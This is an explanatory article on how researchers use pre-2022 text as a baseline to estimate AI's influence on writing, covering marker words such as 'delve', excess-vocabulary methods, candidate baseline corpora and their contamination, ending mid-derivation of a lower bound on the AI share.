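# Using Text from Before 2022 to Measure AI's Influence on Writing and Belief

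## What is measured, and why text from before ChatGPT is needed

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. By repeating that prediction, it can write text of any length, and it can also revise, translate or summarize existing text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the best-known product built on an LLM. A good deal of the writing published since then is AI-assisted, meaning that an LLM wrote or revised all or part of it, and it is often not labeled as such. Researchers compare recent text with text from before the release to measure how much this has changed what people write, say and believe.

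The date is a convenient but imprecise cutoff. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and both could write passable paragraphs, but few people outside software and research used them. ChatGPT differed mainly in how many people used it. In an account that the programmer Willison quotes, OpenAI employees bet beforehand on how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and it reached a million within five days. It later had 800 million users a week, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports that around half of American adults use AI chatbots, with 24% using them daily.

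Most studies therefore divide "before" from "after" at the end of November 2022. A stricter choice is pre-2022 text, meaning text that demonstrably existed in its present form before 1 January 2022. This cutoff is eleven months earlier, but the text may still include a little GPT-2 and GPT-3 output.

### Why AI prose has recognizable habits

LLMs learn from human writing, but they use some words more often than people did before 2022. These are called marker words, and the verb "delve" has become the standard example. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for such words in abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. About 7,300 words had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024, many for obvious reasons (such as "omicron"). Juzek and Ward started with the words that had risen most steeply and discarded those that events or scientific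 advances explained, until they had 50 with no evident explanation. They then had ChatGPT write abstracts for some 10,000 papers from 2020 and compared these with the human-written originals. ChatGPT overused only 21 of the 50 words. "Mash" had become ten times as frequent, but ChatGPT does not overuse it, so its rise needs some other explanation.

The source of the habit is less settled. Juzek and Ward found that the marker words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other plausible training material than in ChatGPT's output. They also found that no regional variety of English used them unusually often. This is evidence against a popular theory that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English, though the regional samples were small.

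Those raters come in after the initial training, when developers show people alternative answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind that people choose. To see how this stage affects vocabulary, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's LLM Llama, one from before the tuning and one from after it. They gave both the first halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts and had them write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the untuned version's text and 51.4 times in the tuned version's. They then imitated the rating by asking 400 people to choose between paired abstracts that differed mainly in how many of the suspect words they contained. People chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

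That is a narrow margin. Juzek and Ward suggest that training on very many such choices turns a faint preference into a strong habit. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. It covers one family of models, and nearly half the participants failed the attention checks or other quality screens. Juzek and Ward had also removed "delve" from the materials because readers had by then turned against it.

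Tuning also seems to narrow a model's range. Trott's *Language models and language change* reviews studies in which tuned models concentrate on fewer candidate words than untuned ones and use a smaller set of names. Practised readers can notice the result. In one experiment Trott describes, five people who often wrote with LLMs were right about 92.7% of the time when they judged whether a person or an LLM had written an article. Four people with little experience were right 56.7% of the time, which is close to guessing. Different models have different styles, however. The linguist Karolina Rudnicka, whose work the Reuters Institute reports, compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Google's Gemini tended to write "blood sugar".

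### The half of the comparison that nobody can observe

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, counted words in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They found "delve" nearly absent before 2023, at its peak in 2024, and much rarer again in 2025. Those are observations. How often scientists would have written "delve" in 2024 in a world without LLMs is a different matter, and no archive can supply the answer. Researchers have to estimate this counterfactual, the text that would have existed had LLMs not come into use, and the only material they have for it is older text. What they want is a difference:

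excess frequency = observed frequency − counterfactual frequency

Suppose a word appeared in 40 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2019, 50 in 2020, 60 in 2021, and 120 in 2024. A researcher who assumes usage would otherwise have stayed at its 2021 level attributes an excess of 60 to LLMs. A researcher who assumes the earlier rise of 10 a year would have continued expects 90 in 2024, and attributes an excess of only 30 to LLMs.

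The choice of baseline hardly matters for a word like "delve", whose use jumped from almost nothing. It matters a great deal for words that were already becoming more common before LLMs arrived, which Juzek and Ward point out is true of almost all the words LLMs overuse. They suggest that LLMs may have sped up an ordinary generational change in word use, since the people who rate answers for AI companies tend to be young.

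The excess can also be negative. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares preprint abstracts with a projection of earlier trends. In both artificial intelligence and statistics, "thereby" appeared more often than projected and "hence" less often.

### Four quantities behind one rising word

Even if the excess for "delve" is real and large, it is a fact about a corpus (a collection of text) and is easily mistaken for a fact about people. Four quantities need to be kept separate.

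A word count directly measures change in the corpus's language. Of the 14,484 words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested, 796 surged after 2022, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". The AI share is the proportion of documents in the corpus that are AI-assisted. Change in unaided language is change in the words people choose when they speak or write without an LLM. Change in belief is change in what people think is true or right when asked to answer without AI help.

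A little arithmetic shows how loosely these hang together. Let *a* be the AI share, *h* the proportion of unassisted abstracts that contain "delve", and *m* the proportion of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The proportion in the whole corpus is then

*f* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *am*

If *h* is 0.1% and no text is AI-assisted, *f* is also 0.1%. Suppose the AI share rises to 20% after LLMs arrive, and 5% of AI-assisted abstracts contain "delve". Then *f* becomes 0.08% + 1%, or 1.08%. The word is almost eleven times as common, even though people writing without AI use it no more often than before.

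But we would see the same 1.08% if no author used an LLM and they had all picked up the word from their reading, raising *h* itself. We can't tell the two cases apart from the count. The AI-assisted share of abstracts containing the word could be about 93%, if LLMs wrote the extra "delves", or zero, if the authors' own habits changed. The word therefore doesn't show whether the author of any one abstract used an LLM.

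Real corpora probably contain both text that a model drafted or edited and text by people whose own vocabulary has shifted. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes excess vocabulary as a mixture of the two. The rise of "delve" in recorded speech makes it more plausible that people's own vocabulary has shifted, though the cause of that rise is open to dispute. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show", and that natural language change could account for some of what linguists see.

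*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that 15.3% of 2024 abstracts show vocabulary shifts consistent with LLM use. It takes the proportion of 2024 abstracts that contain at least one word from a chosen set and subtracts the proportion for 2022, then averages the results for a set of rare words and a set of common ones. If engineers' own word use changed over those two years, some of the 15.3% reflects that change rather than LLM use. But the method also misses AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the chosen words, which makes the estimate too low.

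The AI share can rise even as words associated with AI become rarer in the corpus. If developers in the invented example released models that put "delve" in only 0.5% of abstracts, and the AI share doubled to 40%, the proportion of all abstracts containing the word would fall by about three quarters, to 0.26%. Something similar may explain the real decline of "delve" in 2025, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to updated models and growing public awareness of AI-sounding prose. Authors who delete the word from a ChatGPT draft lower the count without lowering the AI share.

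Marker words are even less direct evidence of what people believe. A biologist who pastes a draft into ChatGPT and accepts "this study delves into" in place of "this study examines" has not changed her mind about her results, and may never say "delves" aloud. Conversely, someone whom a chatbot has talked out of an opinion can describe the change of mind in familiar words, and counting marker words will not detect it. A model may also strengthen a claim while polishing a sentence. If the author lets that pass, the text expresses a stronger opinion than the author holds.

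### The comparison with low-background steel

People who collect old text for these purposes often compare it with low-background steel, steel made before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Steelmaking forces air, or oxygen taken from air, into molten iron, so radioactive particles released by later nuclear tests ended up in the metal. The amounts were harmless in structures such as bridges but interfered with particle detectors, so instrument makers used older steel, some of it from sunken warships. Pant (2025), in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, credits an early version of the comparison to the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald, who posted it on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. Others made the comparison independently at about the same time.

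John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, built a website for such material and named it Low-background Steel. He described its purpose in a June 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces: "The idea was to keep track of stuff that we know humans made." He added that he was not "allergic" to AI content. Some commenters thought the aim was to supply clean training data, so that future models would not learn from the output of earlier ones. Another had measurement in mind and gave the example of databases that record how often people use each word.

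One such database, wordfreq, had already stopped updating. Robyn Speer, who maintained it, explained in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that LLM-generated text now skewed word frequencies on the open web, one of the database's sources. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans", she wrote.

The comparison with steel shows why a dated archive is useful, but it is inexact in several ways. A Geiger counter can establish whether a piece of steel is contaminated, but no instrument can do the same for a paragraph, as Pant notes. Steelworks after 1945 had only contaminated air to use, whereas people still write without AI, though a reader cannot easily tell which new texts are theirs. AI-assisted text also does not decay as fallout does. Fallout declined after a 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and new steel is now clean enough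 for nearly every use.

For measurement, though, the most serious problem with the comparison to steel is that language changes on its own. Clean steel from 1910 is still as good a standard as it ever was, because the thing it stands for has not changed. Abstracts from 2019 show how scientists wrote in 2019, but scientists would have written somewhat differently by 2025 even without ChatGPT. Researchers therefore have to project from old text how people would have written without AI, and that projection can be wrong.

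In the computer science papers that Bekkerman and colleagues examined, for example, the variety of words within a short stretch of text grew quickly from 2015, slowed between about 2020 and 2022, when authors were writing much longer papers during the pandemic, and began to grow again in 2023. The renewed growth looks like an effect of ChatGPT when compared with 2021 alone, but when compared with 2015 to 2019 it looks like a return to the earlier trend, which is how Bekkerman and colleagues interpret it.

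## Choosing a baseline corpus

Researchers project from a collection of old text called a baseline corpus, which they assume contains almost no AI writing. The projection can be no better than the corpus. Whether a corpus is suitable depends partly on the old text alone and partly on how well it matches later text.

A baseline corpus needs trustworthy dates, because a misdated page from 2024 can put AI writing into the baseline. The text also has to be unchanged since its listed date. If a shop owner wrote a web page in 2015 and had ChatGPT rewrite it in 2023, the page may still have its original address and date.

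The baseline and the later text should come from the same kind of source. Comparing newspaper articles from 2019 with blog posts from 2024 would mostly measure the difference between newspapers and blogs. Within one source, the mix of authors, topics and languages should stay roughly stable, because a change in authors can be mistaken for a change in how people write. If the mix changes, researchers need enough information about each document to correct for the change.

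A corpus also needs several years of text from before the cutoff. One year shows a level but no trend, and two years give a fragile trend. If *p* is the frequency of a word, a straight line through 2021 and 2022, continued to 2024, predicts

*p*(2022) + 2 × [*p*(2022) − *p*(2021)] = 3*p*(2022) − 2*p*(2021)

An error of 1 per 10,000 in the 2022 figure therefore becomes an error of 3 per 10,000 in the prediction. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) projected from these two years, but their corpus of 14.4 million PubMed abstracts goes back to 2010. They could therefore repeat the calculation for earlier years and see how much word frequencies normally differ from the projection. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point.

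The last requirement is that the baseline contain little machine text. It need not be perfectly clean. Suppose a proportion *c* of the baseline is AI-assisted and a proportion *a* of the later text, and that people's own habits stay fixed. With *h* and *m* again standing for the proportions of unassisted and AI-assisted documents that contain a given word, the word's frequency differs between the two periods by

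(*a* − *c*)(*m* − *h*)

With *c* at 1% and *a* at 20%, the comparison shows 19 points of AI use instead of 20. A small, steady contamination lowers the estimate by about its own size. Contamination that grows during the baseline years lowers it more, because the fitted trend includes that growth and projects it into later years.

### January or November 2022

The usual cutoff is ChatGPT's release. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 health informatics articles from PubMed, calls it "a practical boundary". *Beyond speculation* (2025), on machine-generated disinformation in several languages, counts all of 2022 as the period before ChatGPT, so its baseline includes December 2022, ChatGPT's first full month.

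Including December 2022 in the baseline hardly matters for journal articles. Review and production take time, so articles published that month were usually finished before ChatGPT was released. But Kobak and colleagues point out that computational journals often publish faster than biomedical and clinical ones, so any effect of LLMs shows up there sooner. Social media posts can appear as soon as they are written, so posts from December 2022 belong with the later text.

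The reason to choose an earlier cutoff than ChatGPT's release is that people could already write with the models that came just before it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) dates the first significant public use of LLMs for writing to March 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, and takes its baseline articles from before that month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets its cutoff at the start of that year. Its data come from Common Crawl, a free archive of repeated scans ("crawls") of the public web. Its control period includes only the 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 and leaves out five from 2022 that also predate ChatGPT.

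Probably very little of the text from those eleven months was written by AI. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of web pages grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, on 8,326 press releases from United Nations country teams. It flagged fewer than 1% in every year before 2022, 1.6% in 2022 and 12.5% in 2023. The 2022 figure is only weak evidence of early AI use, since it would represent about eleven documents if the releases were spread evenly over the sample's twelve years.

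The January 2022 cutoff makes the corpus slightly purer but excludes the most recent year of human prose, which is the most useful year for a projection. It makes more sense where contamination would be hard to undo later. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, used both dates for this kind of reason. They compared authors before and after 30 November 2022, but they also trained a small language model to measure how unfamiliar later writing looks, using only text from before 2022 so that the training data would contain no AI output. When they moved the boundary between the two periods, 84% of authors stayed in the same group. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, avoided the choice by leaving 2022 out of the main comparison, which was between news from 2020–2021 and news from 2023–2024.

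### The candidates

No available corpus meets every requirement. The table sets out the main candidates.

| Corpus | What supplies the date | What it helps to hold steady | Main weakness as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | Publication record | Genre and length; journal and country are on record | Publication lags writing; the pandemic falls just before the cutoff |
| Abstracts on arXiv, a server for preprints | Submission date of each version | Genre and field | Authors revise; fields grow at different speeds |
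| Full papers in PubMed Central | Publication record | Section of the paper | The usable papers are open-access ones |
| Peer reviews on OpenReview, a site used by machine-learning conferences | Conference and posting time | Task and venue | Reviewers can edit; the pool of reviewers grows fast |
| WMT News Crawl, a multilingual news collection | Year of the file | Genre, in many languages | Shuffled sentences without authors or articles |
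| Early Common Crawl crawls | Time of the crawl | Method of collection, roughly | Pages of every age, many of them templates |
| First captures in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of web pages | Time of capture | Newly found pages against newly found pages | Late and missing captures |
| Wikipedia dump (complete copy) of August 2022 | Date of the dump | Genre and house style | Old articles have had years of editing |
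| Reddit and other social media archives | Time of posting | The same authors over time | Deleted or edited posts; lost access |
| Google Books | Year of publication | A very long trend | Reprints, scanning errors, a changing mix of books |
| Podcast transcripts | Date of the episode | Spoken language | Transcription errors; some speakers read from scripts |
| Student essays such as ArgRewrite-v2 | Date of collection | Task and writer | Few writers, at one point in time |

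PubMed comes closest for scientific prose because each record includes detailed information on where the abstract came from. This matters when the mix of sources changes. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of LLM-style vocabulary in no more than 4% of 2024 abstracts from some English-speaking countries, including Britain and Australia, and in over 15% of those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. If the second group's share of PubMed grows, the overall figure rises even when nobody's habits have changed, but researchers can check for this using the authors' affiliations.

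A baseline corpus drawn from arXiv can include text from the wrong version of a preprint. arXiv keeps every version with its own date, but a bulk copy of its records usually gives only the latest abstract, so a preprint from 2021 can come with an abstract rewritten in 2024. A harmless example of such a revision is the paper by Kobak and colleagues, whose title referred to "ChatGPT usage" when it appeared in June 2024 and to "LLM-assisted writing" in a later version.

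Full papers let researchers compare AI use across sections. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares sections such as Methods, Results and Discussion in open-access papers from PubMed Central, and finds that 89% of papers had an excess of LLM-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. That figure is probably higher than abstracts alone would give, because a full paper has many more places where an author might have used an LLM. Using open-access papers probably raises it too, because LLM use is high at some open-access publishers. In the abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, the excess was 19% for MDPI and 18% for Frontiers, compared with 6% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined.

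The writing task on OpenReview is unusually consistent, since reviewers for the same conference answer much the same questions every year. But machine-learning conferences have grown so quickly that many of the later reviewers were not reviewing in 2019, and they belong to the profession most likely to try a new language model early. Reviewers may also revise their reviews after the authors reply, so the researcher has to decide which version to use.

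News Crawl covers the most languages. Juzek used it for 34, ten of which had coverage from 2012, long enough to show ordinary drift. But the files contain single sentences in shuffled order, so a researcher who finds that a word has become more common in German news cannot tell whether a few articles or most of them account for the rise. The researcher also cannot reassemble the articles to run a detector on them, or see whether one newspaper supplied more of the text in later years.

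A web crawl records what is online at the time, so a 2026 crawl still contains pages from 2012. Its AI share therefore rises more slowly than the AI share of new pages. To study new pages, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) drew monthly samples from the Wayback Machine and used the oldest stored copy of each page. It kept only English text, and only the longest paragraph from each page, if that paragraph had at least 100 words. The samples begin in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT. That is long enough to show that the detector found almost no AI text at first, but far too short to establish a trend in style before ChatGPT.

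Visokay and colleagues use three years of Common Crawl pages as a control for later pages from the same archive, but the archive's makeup changes over time. Between January 2019 and August 2026, the share of pages written only in English fell from 39.0% to 35.9%, and the share with 300 words or more rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. Longer pages are easier for a detector to classify, so the shift toward them would by itself make AI writing look more common unless the analysis corrects for length. Common Crawl also misses most social media, which sits behind logins or blocks crawlers.

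A Wikipedia dump is a dated copy of the encyclopedia. The August 2022 dump predates ChatGPT by three months and its text is fixed, but it is hard to find comparable newer text. Brooks and colleagues compared articles from before March 2022 with articles created in August 2024. The older articles had often been polished for years, which could have made them look either more or less like AI prose. Older articles with more edits scored slightly higher for AI, so polishing would, if anything, make the estimate of AI writing in new articles too low.

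Wikipedia's fame causes a second problem. One of the two detectors scores text by how predictable it is to a pair of language models, and those models were trained on Wikipedia. Old articles can score as predictable simply because they were in the training data. The same could happen with any well-known archive from before 2022.

Researchers can use social media archives to compare the same person's writing before and after ChatGPT's release. Doshi and Li did this with public messages on the chat service Discord from 2,100 people who had written enough in both periods. They removed bots and duplicates and balanced the topics between the periods. Following individuals rules out changes in membership as an explanation for any difference, but it also limits the study to people who stayed for years. Brooks and colleagues had no older sample for the Reddit comments they examined. GPTZero scored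 fewer than 1% of 3,000 long comments from 2024 above one half, but they could not tell whether even that share was an increase.

Google Books covers the longest period, but its public data are yearly counts of words and phrases, so researchers can't run an AI detector on them. Publication dates can also differ from when the text was written. A reprint of a 1950s novel can carry a recent date, and a book first published in 2023 may have been finished in 2021. ArgRewrite-v2, by contrast, is a small corpus of student essays from before ChatGPT, with successive drafts by fewer than a hundred writers. It can't show a trend over time, but an experimenter can give the same first drafts to an LLM and compare its revisions with the writers' own.

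### Machine text from before ChatGPT

Web text from before 2022 was not all written by humans. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and it is the best-measured contaminant. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) used 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. It grouped sentences that were translations of each other into sets, with one sentence per language, for a total of 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. In the crawls, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had at least one translation elsewhere on the web.

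Those shares include original sentences and the work of human translators, so they don't measure machine translation alone. The evidence for machine translation comes from the larger sets of matched sentences. Some 57% of the matched sentences belonged to sets in three or more languages, and translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, from an average score of 74.5 for pairs to 68.3 for sets of eight or more. Thompson and colleagues traced a sample of sentences from these largest sets to low-quality articles, such as "six tips for new boat owners", that seemed to have been written first in English, probably to earn advertising money. Few people would pay human translators to put such articles into eight languages.

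Machine translation affects English baselines less than baselines in languages with little text online, where it makes up a large fraction of the web. A baseline in one of those languages may reflect the output of an old translation program as much as the writing of its speakers. If a site that publishes machine translations used a conventional program in 2019 and an LLM in 2024, the AI share also rises even though people haven't written any less.

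Patents are a smaller example of the same problem. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a filtered copy of the April 2019 crawl that developers have used to train language models. C4's largest source was Google's patent site, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filing in a language other than English. That share is an upper limit on machine-translated patents, since some offices also accept a translation from the applicant.

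Software generates other pages from templates by filling names and numbers into fixed sentences. Brooks and colleagues mention the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia, which contain millions of automatically generated pages. Templates can also cause false alarms in a detector. When Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on the old crawls, its false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was reacting to those sites' layout text rather than to prose.

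Programs make "spun" pages by replacing words in a copied article with synonyms so that it looks new to a search engine. The substitutions can be strange enough to recognize. For example, some scientific papers from before ChatGPT say "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence". Less clumsy spinning is hard to find, and there is no web-wide figure for it comparable to the one for translation.

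The use of grammar software is even harder to measure, because a corrected sentence usually keeps no trace of the correction. Grammarly has been on sale since 2009, and word processors flagged faulty sentences long before that. This is acceptable for most purposes, because the question is what LLMs have added to the way people wrote with the tools they already had, and a baseline that includes spelling and grammar checkers suits that question better than one without them. The makers of these tools have since built LLMs into them, which has blurred the boundary between the two.

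Text from early LLMs is the smallest concern. Visokay and colleagues assumed that output from GPT-2 and GPT-3 was negligible on the web before 2022, and tested this with Pangram 4, a commercial detector. It flagged two of 20,100 pages drawn at random from the control crawls. Even if it missed half of all AI pages, the true share would be about 0.02%. Any AI pages in the control crawls make the study's later estimates slightly too low, because the researchers count every flag from that period as a false positive.

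### Backdated pages, later edits and bad transcripts

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* warns that date stamps are unreliable for separating web text from before and after 2022, because a website's owner can change them. The owner may backdate a new article to make the site's archive look fuller, or put a new date on an old one to make it look current.

A copy made by an outside archive is much better evidence, but it shows only that the text existed by the date of the copy. That is enough for a baseline if the Wayback Machine stored the page in 2019, but the text on a page first stored in 2024 may have been written in 2024 or in 2016. Old pages archived late will make the later sample look more human than new writing is.

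Dodge and colleagues met these limits when they dated the pages in C4 by the day the Internet Archive first recorded each address. The archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses, and some of those records were made many months after the page went up. The text came from the 2019 crawl, so a page first archived in 2012 could have been entirely rewritten by then. Dolezal and colleagues avoid this mismatch by taking the text and the date from the same stored copy.

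Errors in converting speech or print to text can look like a change in language. Speech-recognition software makes most of its mistakes on uncommon words, and several marker words are uncommon. Suppose an older program transcribes "delve" correctly 60% of the time and a newer one 90%. If a researcher uses the older program's transcripts for old recordings and the newer program's for recent ones, the word's measured frequency rises by half even if speakers used it equally often. Running one program over all the recordings removes most of this problem, provided the audio still exists.

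Leftover markup and code can also produce false growth in a written corpus, which is why Juzek had to drop Hungarian from the news study. But cleaning a corpus can change whose writing it contains. C4 excluded any page that contained a word from a list of banned terms, and Dodge and colleagues found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English. A researcher who compares a filtered corpus from 2019 with an unfiltered one from 2024 is therefore inadvertently comparing different mixes of authors.

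### Lost access and the end of wordfreq

A baseline is of little use if nobody can collect matching text later. This was partly why Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq. Its README, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms, describes the data as a snapshot of usage "through about 2021" and says another update is unlikely.

Speer's first reason in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* is the generated text on the web. As an example, Speer says that ChatGPT had raised the overall frequency of "delve" about tenfold.

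The second reason is that wordfreq lost Twitter and Reddit as sources of conversational language. Twitter, now X, no longer offers its raw data, and Speer doubts the data would be worth having anyway. Reddit stopped providing public archives and now sells them "at a price that only OpenAI will pay", Speer says. These changes interrupt the data in the period when researchers most need it to measure AI's influence. Copies of old posts survive, but researchers have to collect later posts in another way, which leaves different gaps.

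Speer's last reason is that few people used to mind when someone collected large amounts of text, but people now reasonably suspect that anyone who does it is building a generative AI system. Speer did not want wordfreq to be mistaken for such a project or to help one.

Speer says that nobody has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. That is too strong for 2022 if Visokay and colleagues are right that the web contained little AI text that year. For later years, the claim describes the open web well. It applies less to sources such as recorded conversation or supervised essays, where researchers have some independent knowledge of who produced the words.

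### Why text from before 1900 is a poor control

Researchers who want text that no language model could have influenced can use large digitized collections of books and newspapers printed before 1900. These texts predate article spinners and grammar checkers too, but scanning software has introduced errors. For example, one scan of an 1868 newspaper turns "number" into "num- Der". Library catalogues also sometimes give a modern text an old date, so compilers search for words such as "photon" and "transistor" to find these mistakes.

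Such a collection is a poor control for present-day prose in almost every other respect. Its writers were different people working in different genres for different readers, and it contains no continuous series leading up to 2022. Anyone who naively compared it with articles from 2024 would find enormous changes in vocabulary and sentence length, and would attribute to AI everything that happened to English in the twentieth century. Projecting a trend forward would not help, because a trend fitted to the 1880s and 1890s would have to be extended by well over a hundred years to reach 2022, and even a two-year projection can triple an error in its starting point.

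## Counting the words that became unusually frequent

Many people who died of Covid in 2020 had never been tested, so counts of confirmed deaths were too low. Statisticians instead counted deaths from every cause, which meant they didn't have to establish why any particular person had died. They projected how many people would have died if earlier trends had continued, subtracted that from the number who did die, and called the difference excess mortality.

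Dmitry Kobak, who had worked on such figures during the pandemic, later applied the same reasoning to words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how many abstracts contained each word in 2024 with a projection from earlier years. The paper is the published version of their 2024 preprint and adds half a year of data. The method does not require judging whether any single abstract was written with an LLM. It also does not require samples of LLM prose, so the researchers did not have to guess which models scientists use or what they ask the models to do.

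### From counts to excess

The study covers 15.1 million English-language abstracts that PubMed lists for 2010 to 2024. Kobak and colleagues first removed text that is not part of an abstract, such as copyright lines and "How to cite this article". If a large journal had started adding that phrase in 2023, "cite" would have looked like a word that LLMs favor. The cleaning changed 286,744 abstracts.

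For each word and year, they then counted the abstracts that contain the word. An abstract that uses "crucial" five times counts once, and "delve" and "delves" count as separate words. Dividing this count by the total number of abstracts from that year gives the word's frequency, *p*. The main analysis kept the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

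The researchers left out 2023, which LLMs could already have affected, and extended the line through 2021 and 2022 as described earlier, with one safeguard:

expected frequency = *p*(2022) + 2 × max[*p*(2022) − *p*(2021), 0]

With the "max", the projection continues the trend of a word that was becoming more common but keeps a declining word at its 2022 level. A declining word therefore shows no excess until its frequency rises above that level, which makes the method more conservative than a straight-line projection.

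Two measures compare the observed frequency with the expected one. The frequency gap, another name for the excess frequency, suits common words. The frequency ratio, which is the observed frequency divided by the expected one, suits rare words. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives a gap of 10 points but a ratio of only 1.2. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected and "underscores" almost 14 times. Among common words, "potential" had a gap of 5.2 points and "crucial" had a gap of 3.7.

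The same contrast appears in longer texts. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) compares full papers from MDPI journals in 2021 and 2025, without projecting a trend. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of papers in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025, about 29 times the earlier share. "Enhance" rose by more percentage points, 37.2, to reach 65.3% of papers, but that was only 2.3 times its 2021 share.

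### Virus words and style words

Words also exceed their projections for reasons unrelated to LLMs. "Zika", for example, was 40 times as frequent as expected in 2017. To separate such cases, Kobak and colleagues took all 900 words that had shown a marked excess in any year from 2013 to 2024 and sorted them by hand into content words, such as "masks", which belong to a particular subject, and style words, such as "intricate", which could appear in a paper on any subject. They did this without seeing which year each word came from, so their expectations about 2024 could not influence the sorting.

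There were up to 190 excess words a year during Covid, almost all of them content words like "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were style words, and about two thirds of the style words were verbs. Counting the different forms of a word as one word lowers the totals to 180 for 2021 and 343 for 2024.

This difference in kind is better evidence of LLM use than the totals. A new disease or technique brings new nouns, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would make cardiologists and entomologists start writing "showcasing" in the same year. Searching published text for such words is more reliable than asking a chatbot which words it overuses. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* included words that ChatGPT had suggested, and some of these, such as "moreover" and "furthermore", had become rarer.

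### A lower bound on the AI share

In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. If the projection is right and people's own vocabulary did not change, LLMs account for the entire increase, so at least 5.2% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The true share is probably higher, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some of the abstracts it edits would have contained the word anyway.

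Using many marker words raises this lower bound. Adding up the words' separate gaps would count an abstract twice if it contained two of them, so Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set and compared their share with the projected share. For one set, they took every 2024 style word below a cutoff frequency and tried different cutoffs. The largest gap, 13.6 percentage points, came from the 291 words that each appeared in fewer than 2% of abstracts. For the other set, they picked ten common words by hand, including "additionally", "insights" and "within", and found a gap of 13.4 points. Averaging the two gaps gives their headline result that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were AI-assisted. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this is at least roughly 200,000 papers a year. By comparison, a set of four Covid words had a gap of 6.9 points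 in 2021.

The two sets share no words, and Kobak and colleagues treat their agreement as a sign that the result is robust. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a few odd words. But both sets come from the same abstracts and the same two baseline years, so an error in the projection could affect both.

The preprint has lower figures because its data stop at the end of June 2024. Kobak and colleagues found 382 excess words in those data, 319 of them style words, and gaps of 11.1 and 11.0 points, which they summarized as "at least 10%". Abstracts from after June raised the average for the year, as expected if LLM use was still growing.

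The published version's overall lower bound is 13.5%, but the bound ranges from about 5% for Britain and Australia to 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suggest that the true share for all of PubMed may be closer to the highest bounds, since those may come from the authors who edit an LLM's wording least. But computational researchers in China may instead use LLMs more than others do, and the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

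### A tighter bound

In August 2026, Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Kobak found a way to get more out of the same counts. Their paper, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, starts from the equation that the first section used for "delve", with different letters:

*q* = (1 − *b*) × p_human + *b* × p_LLM

Here *b* is the AI share and *q* is the proportion of all documents that contain the word. The proportion that would contain it without LLMs is p_human, and the proportion of AI-assisted documents that contain it is p_LLM. Subtracting p_human from both sides gives

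*q* − p_human = *b* × (p_LLM − p_human)

and therefore

*b* = (*q* − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can observe *q* and project p_human from older text, but they don't know p_LLM. They do know that it can't be more than 1, since a word can't appear in more than all of the documents. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible, and so makes *b* as small as possible:

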